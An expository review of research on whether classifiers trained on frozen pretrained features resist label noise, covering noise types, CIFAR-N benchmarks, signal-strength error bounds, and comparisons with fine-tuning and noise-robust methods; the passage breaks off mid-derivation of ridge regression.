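# Are pretrained features robust to label noise? The evidence from classifiers trained on frozen representations

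## Label noise, frozen features and what "robust" can mean

Label noise means wrong labels in the data a classifier learns from. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or a skin lesion to one of eight diagnoses. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they collect examples, label them, and adjust the program until its predictions match the labels. Labels from crowd workers and web pages are cheap but unreliable, and experts disagree with one another. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites disagreement rates of 10–40% between observers in dermatology.

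Most modern classifiers have two parts. The encoder is a large neural network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, its features. The head is a small classifier on top; a linear head scores each class with a weighted sum of the features and picks the class with the highest score. End-to-end training fits both parts together, from scratch, on the labelled data. The alternative is to start from a pretrained encoder, one already trained on other data or without labels. Training without labels usually means self-supervised pretraining, where the task comes from the data itself. SimCLR, a widely used method of this kind, makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the encoder to give the copies similar vectors and different pictures dissimilar ones. Because this process uses no human labels, labelling mistakes cannot affect it.

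Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compare the two usual ways to use a pretrained encoder on a new task. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the encoder frozen, while fine-tuning updates all the weights. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy against 83% for linear probing on test images like the training images, but 59% against 66% on test images of a different kind. They studied changes in the images, not errors in the labels, but the trade-off matters for both. Updating the encoder lets it adapt to the new task, but also lets flaws in the new task's data alter it.

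Frozen features appeal to people with unreliable labels. If the encoder learned nothing from the bad labels, a simple head trained on its features can perhaps ignore them. Whether the head can do so depends partly on how the labels went wrong.

### Three kinds of label noise

A noise transition matrix gives the probability that an item of each true class carries each label in the training set. In the invented example below, rows are true classes and columns are training labels. The annotators often confuse cats with dogs but never mislabel trucks.

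| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is class-dependent noise, which many papers call asymmetric noise. The chance of an error depends only on the picture's true class. If the three classes are equally common, about 27% of all labels are wrong.

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. At a rate of 40%, every diagonal entry would be 0.6 and every other entry 0.2. The table also has 40% of cats mislabeled, but there "cat" leads the next most common label by only 0.6 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.2 under symmetric noise. If annotators called more than half of the cats dogs, "dog" would become the most common label for cats. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*,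 keep the rate below 50% for this reason when they flip each class to one particular other class.

Researchers define symmetric noise differently. Some pick the replacement label only from the wrong classes, while others pick from all classes, including the right one. With ten classes, the second method restores the original label one time in ten, so a nominal rate of 40% makes only 36% of the labels wrong. This difference alone can throw off comparisons between papers by a few percentage points of noise.

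With instance-dependent noise, the matrix changes from one input to the next. For a sharp photograph of a cat, the top row might be 0.98, 0.02 and 0, while for a blurred one taken from behind it might be 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Most cat photographs like the blurred one would then be labelled "dog", and a classifier that learned the usual label for them would get these cats wrong. Human labelling errors tend to be instance-dependent, because people make more mistakes on ambiguous pictures.

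Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Noise*, write the general case as a formula. Let η(x) be the list of probabilities of the true classes for an input x, E(x) the transition matrix at that input, and η̃(x) the probabilities of the noisy labels. Then

$$\tilde\eta(x) = E(x)^\top \eta(x).$$

If a picture is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, applying the matrix in the table gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 and "dog" 0.42. "Cat" is still the more likely label, but its lead has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.16, so a learner needs more examples to detect it.

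### The CIFAR datasets

Much of the research on label noise uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created. According to the datasets' home page, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, in 20 groups of five related classes.

The original labels are nearly all correct, so researchers corrupt the training labels, leave the test labels alone, and report clean accuracy, meaning accuracy against correct test labels. *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2021) follows the standard recipe for class-dependent noise. On CIFAR-10, the recipe relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps cats and dogs. On CIFAR-100, it relabels each class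 as the next one in its group.

When experimenters corrupt labels deliberately, they know exactly which labels are wrong, but the errors aren't ones people made by looking at the images. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, together called CIFAR-N, address this by adding labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to the CIFAR training images alongside the original labels. *Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) uses two label sets for CIFAR-10N, with about 10% and about 40% of labels wrong, and one for CIFAR-100N, with about 40% wrong.

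### Why end-to-end networks memorise wrong labels

A large network trained end to end can fit wrong labels as exactly as right ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, which is no better than guessing. With the training settings unchanged, fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network matched 95.20% of the random labels. Part of the explanation is capacity. They proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, that is roughly 103,000 weights,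 far fewer than their Inception network had. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

But memorisation usually takes time. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network for a single pass through the data from 100 random starts. With real data, it classified many examples correctly every time and others wrongly every time. When noise replaced the real inputs or labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, then memorise the exceptions. Clean accuracy therefore tends to rise early in training and then fall as the network fits the wrong labels.

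Many remedies rely on that order of events. Some engineers stop training early. Others trust the examples with a small loss (the measure of mismatch between prediction and label), on the theory that correct labels are easier to fit. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) introduces a penalty that keeps the network close to its early predictions. Without the penalty, the network still overfit the wrong labels, even when its own running predictions served as targets.

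Baygorrea and Gomes measure memorisation as the share of wrongly labelled training examples for which the network predicts the wrong label. The predictions of their small handwritten-digit networks came to carry more and more information about the particular errors in the training set. They carried almost no information about wrong labels generated by the same method for new images. So the networks had stored individual mistakes, and the noise contained no general rule for them to learn.

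Networks can fit wrong labels faster than right ones, and they can memorise wrong labels without losing accuracy on clean data. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that two-layer networks trained on arithmetic fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones in the first passes through the data, when every update used the whole training set. Networks trained on handwritten digits showed a similar order. The language models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) learned addition from a set of sums that included wrong ones, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They started to memorise the wrong sums only after about 5,000 training steps, and finished with near-perfect accuracy both at reproducing those wrong answers and at solving unseen sums correctly. In image classification with many wrong labels, however, memorising the errors has generally gone together with lower clean accuracy.

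End-to-end training can change the encoder until even a mislabelled picture lands on the side of the boundary that matches its wrong label. A linear head on a frozen encoder can adjust only its own weights, of which it has 5,130 with 512 features and ten classes.

### Three claims under one word

Researchers who call pretrained features "robust to label noise" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often gives little support to another.

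The weakest claim is that frozen features do not change when the new task's labels are wrong, which is true by construction because the encoder computes the vectors without using the labels. Li and Wang make this point about frozen encoders for medical images, but their measurements show that unchanged features do not guarantee an accurate classifier. With 40% of the labels wrong, the average distance between images under the same label rose only from 26.32 to 26.95, but the distance between classes shrank from 10.88 to 4.45. The vectors were the same, but the mislabelled images were counted towards the wrong classes. On a set of skin images, a linear probe on features from DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, fell in balanced accuracy (the hit rate averaged over the classes) from 62.2% with clean labels to 40.9% with 40% symmetric noise.

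A much stronger claim is that a head trained on those features with wrong labels still predicts the right ones. This is the claim that matters to anyone with a noisy dataset, and only experiments can settle it. The argument is that good features already place pictures of the same class close together, so mislabelled pictures sit among a majority of correctly labelled neighbours, and a linear boundary is too simple to bend around each of them.

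Zhang and Yao (2020), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Noisy Label Learning*, tested the idea by retraining the encoder and classifier separately. They first trained a whole network on clean CIFAR labels. When they then froze its encoder and retrained only the classifier on noisy labels, accuracy came close to the clean network's within a few epochs and stayed there. When they instead froze the classifier and retrained the encoder on noisy labels, accuracy rose and then fell, much as it did when the whole network trained on noisy labels. The pattern held for symmetric noise of 40% and 50% and for class-dependent noise of 20%. These results clearly show that the damage happens mostly in the encoder, but the frozen encoder had learned from correct labels for the same task, which people with noisy datasets rarely have. Zhang and Yao's own method uses a self-supervised encoder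 instead, and Zhu and colleagues later got state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-N with a plain linear classifier on self-supervised features.

In some papers, "robust" means that a probe trained on frozen features beats an end-to-end network trained on the same noisy labels. Others use the word only when the probe does nearly as well as it would with clean labels. A probe can meet the first standard and still fall far short of the second.

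The remaining claim is that features are useful even when the encoder itself has learned from wrong labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) mentions earlier findings of this sort, and Ketha and Ramaswamy find that simple probes on the inner layers of networks that memorised wrong labels often predict the right class better than the networks do. Zhang and Yao found the encoder fragile, but they measured something different. They judged the retrained encoder through a classifier fixed in advance, while Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted a new probe to the features, which can recover information that the network's own output layer misuses.

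### What researchers dispute

Frozen features stay fixed during training, so most of the disagreement is about the head. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, found that a linear head can overfit badly. On one frozen encoder, 40% symmetric noise cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.8% to 49.0% at the default settings, though stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) recovered most of the lost accuracy. That head had 12,810 weights and only 5,000 training images, so a linear head is not always small relative to its data.

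Researchers also disagree about whether noise-robust methods still help once the encoder is frozen. Zhu and colleagues argue for ignoring the noise. Li and Wang found that several such methods beat ordinary training on frozen medical features, but that the best one under symmetric noise was not the best under class-dependent noise. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), setting aside suspect labels modestly raised the accuracy of probes on a new kind of image, from 83.2% to 85.2%.

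Nodet and colleagues report that fine-tuned encoders outperform frozen ones under label noise when the training method is itself noise-robust. This is evidence against the view that encoders should never be trained on noisy labels.

Two harder problems get less attention, partly because random label flips are so easy to produce. Real labeling errors can be systematic, meaning that a classifier could learn to predict them from the input, and good features might then help the head learn them. The encoder may also have learned to rely on a spurious feature, one that went with the label in its training data for reasons unrelated to the label's meaning, such as the grass behind a cow. Freezing the encoder prevents the new labels from changing it, but also preserves its reliance on that feature.

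## The case for training a plain linear classifier and ignoring the noise

Zhang and Yao traced most of the damage from wrong labels to the encoder and built a method called REED on that finding. They train an encoder on the unlabelled CIFAR images with SimCLR, freeze it, and train a classifier on its features with the noisy labels. They use that classifier to sort the labels into credible and doubtful, replace some of the doubtful ones with its predictions, and retrain a whole network on the result.

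Without the final retraining, the method is a plain classifier on frozen features. On CIFAR-10 this classifier reached 91.8% accuracy at a nominal symmetric noise rate of 20%, 91.7% at 50%, 90.8% at 80% and 89.1% at 90%. Over the same range, the best-epoch accuracy of an ordinary network trained end to end on such labels fell from 86.8% to 42.7%. At the 90% rate, that network averaged only 16.8% over its last ten epochs. The frozen encoder was a ResNet-50 and the end-to-end network a smaller ResNet-18, so part of the gap may reflect size. But size doesn't obviously explain why the classifier on frozen features lost 2.7 points as noise increased while the end-to-end network lost 44.1.

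The plain classifier's accuracy was steady, but at most noise rates it was lower than that of DivideMix, which trains two networks and treats images with suspect labels as unlabelled. DivideMix reached 95.2% at 20% noise and 93.0% at 80%. The plain classifier overtook it only at 90%, where DivideMix fell to 75.5%. Full REED beat both at every rate, and on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise the retraining added 11.5 points. Zhang and Yao therefore used the plain classifier to sort labels, not as the final model. Four years later, Zhu and colleagues proposed using it alone and offered a theory of why that should work.

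### Relative signal strength

The theory starts from a question about a single input: how much of the evidence for the right class survives in the noisy labels? With η(x) for the true-class probabilities and η̃(x) for the noisy-label ones, as before, Zhu and colleagues define the relative signal strength as

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \min_{j}\ \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)},$$

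where 0/0 counts as infinity. For a given class j, the denominator is the lead of the most probable true class over j. The numerator is the lead of the most probable noisy label over j. The ratio is the share of the lead that the noise leaves intact, and the minimum picks the class for which the least is left.

For the earlier picture that is a cat with probability 0.9, the lead of "cat" over "dog" shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16, a ratio of 0.2. Its lead over "truck" shrinks from 0.9 to 0.58, a ratio of 0.64. The relative signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.2.

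If the most common noisy label at an input is a wrong class, setting j to that class makes the numerator zero, so the signal strength is zero. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, so, ties aside, it is positive exactly where the most common noisy label is also the most probable true class.

Suppose there are ten classes, symmetric noise makes 40% of labels wrong, and a picture clearly shows a cat. The label "cat" has probability 0.6, and each of the nine wrong labels has probability 0.4/9, or about 0.044. The clean lead is 1 and the noisy lead is 0.556, so the relative signal strength is 0.556. With K classes and a fraction r of wrong labels, the relative signal strength is 1 − rK/(K − 1). The formula also holds for ambiguous pictures, because symmetric noise shrinks every lead by the same factor.

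Other measures of distance between η and η̃ can rank noise problems in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues consider an input whose three classes have probabilities 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25. One noise process changes these to 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05, and another changes them to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The second result is closer to the original by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. But the first has a slightly higher relative signal strength (0.69 against 0.67) because it better preserves the lead of the most probable class, and a classifier only has to pick that class.

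### Bounds on the error

The theorems concern excess error, meaning a classifier's error rate on correct labels minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the relative signal strength exceeds some value κ on all but a fraction ε of inputs. They prove that every learning method trained on n noisy examples has, on the worst problem of this kind, an expected excess error of at least

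$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}\right),$$

where Ω hides a constant factor.

The ε term comes from a construction in which a fraction ε of the inputs lie at one point where annotators always write "class 1", whatever the true class is. These labels carry no information about the true class, so a learner can only guess there, and a guess among K classes is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. The other term is the usual error from learning on a finite sample, multiplied by 1/κ because noise makes the labels weaker evidence of the true class.

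Next they analyse noise-ignorant training, which picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. Its expected excess error is at most

$$\varepsilon + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right),$$

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. V is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the head can produce.

The step that makes this work is short. At an input with signal strength above κ, suppose the classifier picks class j. By the definition of the ratio, the true probability it gives up by picking j is less than 1/κ times the noisy-label probability it gives up. At the remaining inputs it can lose at most 1. Averaging over all inputs gives

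$$\text{excess error on true labels} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,(\text{excess error on noisy labels}).$$

A classifier that predicts the noisy labels about as well as possible must therefore predict the correct labels nearly as well as possible, apart from the fraction ε. Predicting noisy labels is ordinary supervised learning, for which standard bounds exist.

The two bounds depend on κ and n in the same way, and their ε terms differ only by a factor of (K − 1)/K. In this sense, no method can do much better than noise-ignorant training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Hyungki Im and Paul Grigas reached a similar conclusion for two classes in 2023.

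Because κ multiplies √n, reducing the signal strength to κ requires 1/κ² times as much data to keep the same bound. For ten classes with 40% symmetric noise, that is 1/0.556², or about 3.2 times the data. For the cat picture with a signal strength of 0.2, it would be 25 times.

The bounds show how error scales but give little information about its size. The finite-sample term is 16√((V log n + 2V log K + 4)/2n), divided by κ. A linear head with 512 features and ten classes has a V of about 5,000. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the expression is about 14 before the division by κ, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. "Nearly optimal" also refers to the worst case, so a method that makes correct assumptions about a particular kind of noise can still do better on that kind.

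Some inputs may have a signal strength only slightly above zero, so Zhu and colleagues prove another version in which the share of inputs with signal at or below κ is at most Cκ^α + ε. The excess error is then ε plus a term that shrinks like n^(−α/(2+2α)). With α = 1, halving that term takes 16 times the data instead of four. In this version, ε can be exactly the share of inputs whose most common label is wrong.

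### Immunity

A problem is immune to label noise if, at every input, the most common noisy label is also the most probable true class. Then ε is zero, and training that ignores the noise approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow. Zhu and colleagues prove two exact conditions for immunity.

If every input belongs to one class with certainty, immunity holds exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of the transition matrix at every input. With ten classes, immunity can hold with just under 90% of labels wrong, if the wrong labels are spread evenly enough over the other nine classes. The matrix in the cat, dog and truck example meets the condition because 0.6 is larger than 0.4. Immunity fails when class-dependent noise relabels more than half of a class as one other class.

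If inputs can be ambiguous, the guarantee holds for all clean probabilities only when the noise is symmetric, though its rate may vary from input to input. Suppose a poor thumbnail has probability 0.55 of being a cat and 0.45 of being a truck. Under the same matrix, annotators label 40% of cats as dogs and label every truck correctly, so "cat" falls to 0.33, "dog" gets 0.22, and "truck" becomes the most probable label at 0.45. Asymmetric noise can therefore change the most probable label for an ambiguous input even when it never does so for a clear one.

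Zhu and colleagues checked the thresholds in simulation. Logistic regression on two overlapping clusters of points had 92.1% accuracy with no labels flipped and 89.2% with 40% flipped. Accuracy then dropped to 65.1% with 50% flipped and 20.4% with 55% flipped. On handwritten digits, a small network trained for ten epochs had 98.0% accuracy with half the labels wrong, 84.9% with 85% wrong, and 9.1% with 90% wrong.

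### The two-step recipe

Large networks trained end to end memorise label errors, so Zhu and colleagues apply the theory only to the classifier head. They compute features with an encoder trained without the noisy labels, which keeps the errors out of the features. They then fit a logistic regression to those features as if every label were correct.

Cross-validation against the noisy labels chooses two settings for the linear head. One is the strength of a penalty on large weights, picked from seven values, and the other is a limit of 10, 20, 50 or 100 optimiser steps. This procedure needs no clean labels, which is an advantage over methods whose settings were fixed by hand for a benchmark. But the step limit is a mild form of early stopping, and the penalty also restrains the head, so "ignoring the noise" here means using no correction for it. Wang and Zhang found that a head fitted without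 such restraint can overfit badly.

The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, next to the signal strength and data requirement that the formulas above imply.

| Wrong labels | Relative signal strength | Data for the same bound | DINOv2 features | SimCLR features (CIFAR images only) | ImageNet features | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1× | 99.25 | 92.48 | 90.17 | 41.37 |
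| 20% | 0.78 | 1.7× | 99.23 | 91.74 | 89.01 | 40.97 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 3.2× | 99.10 | 91.13 | 87.55 | 40.45 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 9× | 99.02 | 91.07 | 86.40 | 37.28 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 81× | 95.50 | 89.11 | 82.03 | 26.74 |
| 90% | 0 | no amount is enough | 10.13 | 10.08 | 10.82 | 10.28 |

The SimCLR and ImageNet encoders are both ResNet-50 networks. The ImageNet encoder was trained on that dataset's human labels, so its features depend on labels, but not on the new task's incorrect ones. With every encoder, accuracy hardly changes until most labels are wrong, and it collapses where the signal reaches zero. The accuracy before the collapse depends on the encoder. A linear classifier on raw pixels is also robust to the noise, with an accuracy of about 41%.

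The collapse at 90% is compatible with Zhang and Yao's result of 89.1% at the same nominal rate, also on SimCLR features from a ResNet-50. They drew replacement labels from all ten classes, so only 81% of their labels were wrong. The correct label had a probability of 0.19 and each other label had 0.09, which gives a signal strength of 0.1. That is close to the 80% row of the table, where Zhu and colleagues got 89.11%. The agreement between the two experiments is some of the best evidence that the flat curve is real, at least for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10.

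### Human labels on CIFAR-N

Human labeling errors are a harder test. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2021) collected labels from three workers for each CIFAR-10 training image. Its "Aggregate" set uses the majority vote and has 9.03% wrong labels. Three "Random" sets each use one answer per image and have 17–18% wrong labels. The "Worst" set uses a wrong answer whenever any worker gave one, and has 40.21% wrong labels. CIFAR-100N has only one worker's label per image.

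Zhu and colleagues compared their recipe with the leading entries on the CIFAR-N leaderboard. The main rival is *ProMix* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which trains a whole network on the noisy set. Within each class, it treats the examples with the smallest loss as correctly labelled, then adds others for which the network confidently predicts the given label. It uses the remaining images as unlabelled data, with the network's own predictions as provisional labels.

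| Method | Images from outside CIFAR | Aggregate | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on DINOv2 | yes | 98.69 | 95.71 | 83.17 |
| ProMix | no | 97.65 | 96.34 | 73.79 |
| DivideMix | no | 95.01 | 92.56 | 71.13 |
| Linear head on SimCLR ResNet-50 | no | 91.78 | 87.84 | 57.95 |
| Linear head on ImageNet ResNet-50 | yes | 89.18 | 85.32 | 62.89 |

The head on DINOv2 features beat ProMix by about one point on Aggregate and by more than nine on CIFAR-100N. It also won on the three Random sets, scoring 98.65–98.80% against ProMix's 97.39–97.55%, but lost on Worst by 0.63 points. Zhu and colleagues call the result state of the art across the noise levels, but that is true of only five of the six label sets.

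The comparison does not control for data. *DINOv2* (2023) describes pretraining on LVD-142M, a set of 142 million images, while ProMix learns from 50,000 CIFAR images. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), the makers of LVD-142M started with a few million seed images from curated sets such as ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks, then retrieved visually similar ones from about 1.2 billion web images. The training itself uses no labels, but people had already chosen and sorted many of the seed images. An encoder trained on LVD-142M did better on most benchmarks than one trained on 142 million random images from the same source.

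In the SimCLR row, which uses no outside data, the recipe trails ProMix by 8.5 points on Worst and by almost 16 on CIFAR-100N, and it trails DivideMix as well. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports 81.57% on Worst for a nine-layer convolutional network, against 87.84% for the SimCLR head, so the result is still decent. Because the record scores come from DINOv2, which was pretrained on outside data, they cannot show that ignoring noise is better than handling it.

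This may not matter much to someone with a noisy dataset, because anyone can download DINOv2. The useful comparison gives every method the same encoder, and developers of noise-robust methods have started to use pretrained encoders too. *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) describes the state of the art as LRA-diffusion combined with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions.

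The probe also looks worse beside its own clean-label score than beside the leaderboard. With correct labels, the linear head on DINOv2 features reached 99.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.85% on CIFAR-100. With the Worst labels, its CIFAR-10 error rate rose from 0.75% to 4.29%, and on CIFAR-100N its accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Symmetric noise at 40% had lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.15 points, less than a twentieth of the loss from human errors at the same overall rate.

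### How many inputs carry no signal

In the theory, a loss of this kind comes from inputs where the most common label is wrong, and Zhu and colleagues tried to estimate how many there are. They trained one linear classifier on DINOv2 features with CIFAR-10's clean labels and another with the Worst labels. They used the classifiers' predicted probabilities as estimates of η and η̃ to compute the relative signal strength at each test image. From the distribution, they conjecture that at most about 4% of inputs carry no signal, even though 40.21% of the Worst labels are wrong.

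The way Worst was built makes a gap between the two figures plausible, and it also makes Worst unusually difficult. Suppose each worker mislabels a particular cat photograph as a dog with probability p, independently of the others. In a Random set, "dog" is the more likely label only if p exceeds one half. In Worst, the label is "dog" unless all three workers got it right, so "dog" is more likely once (1 − p)³ falls below one half, which happens at p ≈ 0.21. A photograph that only one worker in four gets wrong is therefore mislabeled more often than not. Most photographs are easier than that. Wei and colleagues found that all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images.

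The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it may look. It comes from the same features and the same kind of linear head as the result it is meant to explain. The estimated signal is zero wherever the two classifiers pick different classes, whether because the labels are misleading or because a head fitted its sample poorly. The 3.5-point drop in test accuracy with noisy labels therefore almost guarantees an estimate of about that size. The estimate also requires clean labels, so nobody could compute it for a dataset that has only noisy ones.

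Accuracy can fall quickly as noise increases when label errors depend on the image. Zhu and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 labels using a standard recipe for synthetic instance-dependent noise. The head on DINOv2 features scored 98.20% with 30% of labels wrong, 93.35% with 40% and 74.67% with 50%. It had scored 99.11% with half the labels wrong at random.

### Robust losses and fine-tuning

Ignoring the noise was close to the best policy on frozen DINOv2 features, though not always the best. Zhu and colleagues tried four alternatives to the usual cross-entropy loss. Mean absolute error and the sigmoid loss limit the influence of any single badly fitted example. The other two were early-learning regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly.

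| Training of the linear head | Aggregate | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (noise-ignorant) | 98.69 | 95.71 | 83.17 |
| Mean absolute error | 99.04 | 95.55 | 82.55 |
| Sigmoid loss | 98.86 | 96.66 | 82.03 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 98.49 | 95.60 | 82.75 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97.66 | 95.47 | 82.85 |

The sigmoid loss removed about a fifth of the errors on Worst, which put the recipe ahead of ProMix. So part of the excess error on Worst was avoidable and not due to missing signal. On CIFAR-100N, plain cross-entropy beat all four. Differences of a point or less on one encoder are weak evidence for a general rule in either direction.

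Fine-tuning made a bigger difference. Zhu and colleagues followed the procedure that Kumar and colleagues recommend for clean labels, training the head first and then updating the whole network. The second step improved every encoder's accuracy with clean labels, raising a small version of DINOv2 from 96.09% to 98.23% on CIFAR-10, but it usually reduced accuracy with noisy labels. The same DINOv2 encoder fell from 94.80% to 93.29% on Aggregate and from 91.14% to 67.42% on Worst. The ImageNet encoder, however, gained 2.9 points on Aggregate and one on CIFAR-100N, though it lost more than 13 on Worst.

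Memorisation is the likely cause of the collapse on Worst. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10N with ordinary cross-entropy. After 40 epochs the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels. After two epochs on the Worst labels, though, one network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the training labels, almost exactly the share that was wrong. The harm therefore depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. The collapse is evidence against long, uncorrected fine-tuning, but it does not show whether a shorter or noise-robust version would beat the frozen encoder.

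### What the guarantee assumes

The upper bound assumes that the head can represent the noisy-optimal classifier, the rule that picks the most common noisy label at every input. Under symmetric noise this rule is the same as the best clean classifier, so the assumption only requires features in which a linear boundary can separate the classes. Raw pixels don't meet this requirement, which is why their curve in the table above is flat and low. Under instance-dependent noise the rule may be more complicated, for example "dog" for blurred cats seen from behind and "cat" for all other cats. If no linear head can represent that rule, the bound no longer applies. A head that can't fit the annotators' mistakes might still predict the right class, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

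It also assumes that the most common label is right on all but a small fraction of inputs. That may not hold on CIFAR-100N, where Wei and colleagues found that the most common label workers gave was wrong for pine trees, shrews and streetcars. They attribute much of the noise to similar-looking classes and tiny images. If typical pictures in those classes tend to get the wrong label, a head that predicts the noisy labels perfectly will misclassify them, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. This could explain part of the 9.7-point loss on CIFAR-100N, but nobody has measured how much.

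The theorem and the experiment also use different training objectives. The theorem covers a head that minimises the number of disagreements with the noisy labels, while logistic regression minimises a smooth substitute for that number. The two lead to the same classifier when the head can match the noisy-label probabilities, which is a stricter requirement than predicting the most likely label.

### Later results

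Other researchers developed similar methods around the same time. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) proposes classifying each image by a weighted vote among its nearest neighbours in the feature space of a frozen foundation model. Unlike a plain linear classifier, this method does not ignore the noise, since the weights are meant to discount unreliable labels.

*LiLAW* (2025) comes closest to an independent replication. It tests a linear probe on the CIFAR-100-M dataset, using a scheme that reweights examples by difficulty. Accuracy with the scheme fell from 80.85% with clean labels to 76.77% at 40% symmetric noise. The scheme added at most 0.88 points over a plain probe in that range, so the plain probe lost about five points. That is more than the DINOv2 head lost on CIFAR-10 but far less than end-to-end training usually loses. The experiment used only synthetic noise,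 so it is not evidence about the human-label results.

The strongest counterexample is Li and Wang's skin-image result, in which 20% symmetric noise lowered the balanced accuracy of a linear probe on DINOv2 features by 15 points. With eight diagnoses and the errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the relative signal strength at that rate is 0.77. This is practically the same as on CIFAR-10, where a DINOv2 head lost 0.02 points under the same noise. The theory can therefore explain the 15-point loss only through the finite-sample term, which grows when the classes are hard to separate and have few examples each. Balanced accuracy makes the loss larger because it gives rare diagnoses the same weight as common ones, whereas the theorems concern the ordinary error rate.

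## When a linear classifier on frozen features fits the wrong labels

With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, the plain linear head on DINOv2 features lost 0.15 points of accuracy. A linear head on another frozen encoder, EfficientNet-B0, lost almost 40 points with the same kind and rate of noise. The encoders differ in quality, but most of the gap probably arose because the EfficientNet head had a tenth as many training images, many features per image, and a default penalty on large weights that nobody had adjusted to the data.

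### How label noise enters the head

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. People more often train heads with logistic regression, but ridge regression has an exact solution, which makes the effect of wrong labels visible. Let F be the table of frozen features, with n rows for the training images and d columns for the features. Let Ŷ be the table of noisy labels, with one column per class and a 1 in the column of each image's label. Ridge regression picks the weights W that minimise

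$$\|\hat Y - FW\|^2 + \beta\|W\|^2,$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

$$W = (F^\top F + \beta I)^{-1}F^\top \hat Y.$$

To see what this does, split F into perpendicular directions, F = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ (the singular value decomposition). Each vᵢ is a direction in feature space. The singular value sᵢ measures how much the training images vary along it, and uᵢ lists where each of the n images lies along it, scaled to length 1. With λᵢ = sᵢ², the head's scores on the training images become

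$$FW = \sum_{i=1}^{d} b_i\,u_i\,(u_i^\top \hat Y), \qquad b_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\beta}.$$

The product uᵢᵀŶ measures how well the labels line up with direction i, and the factor bᵢ, between 0 and 1, shrinks this product.

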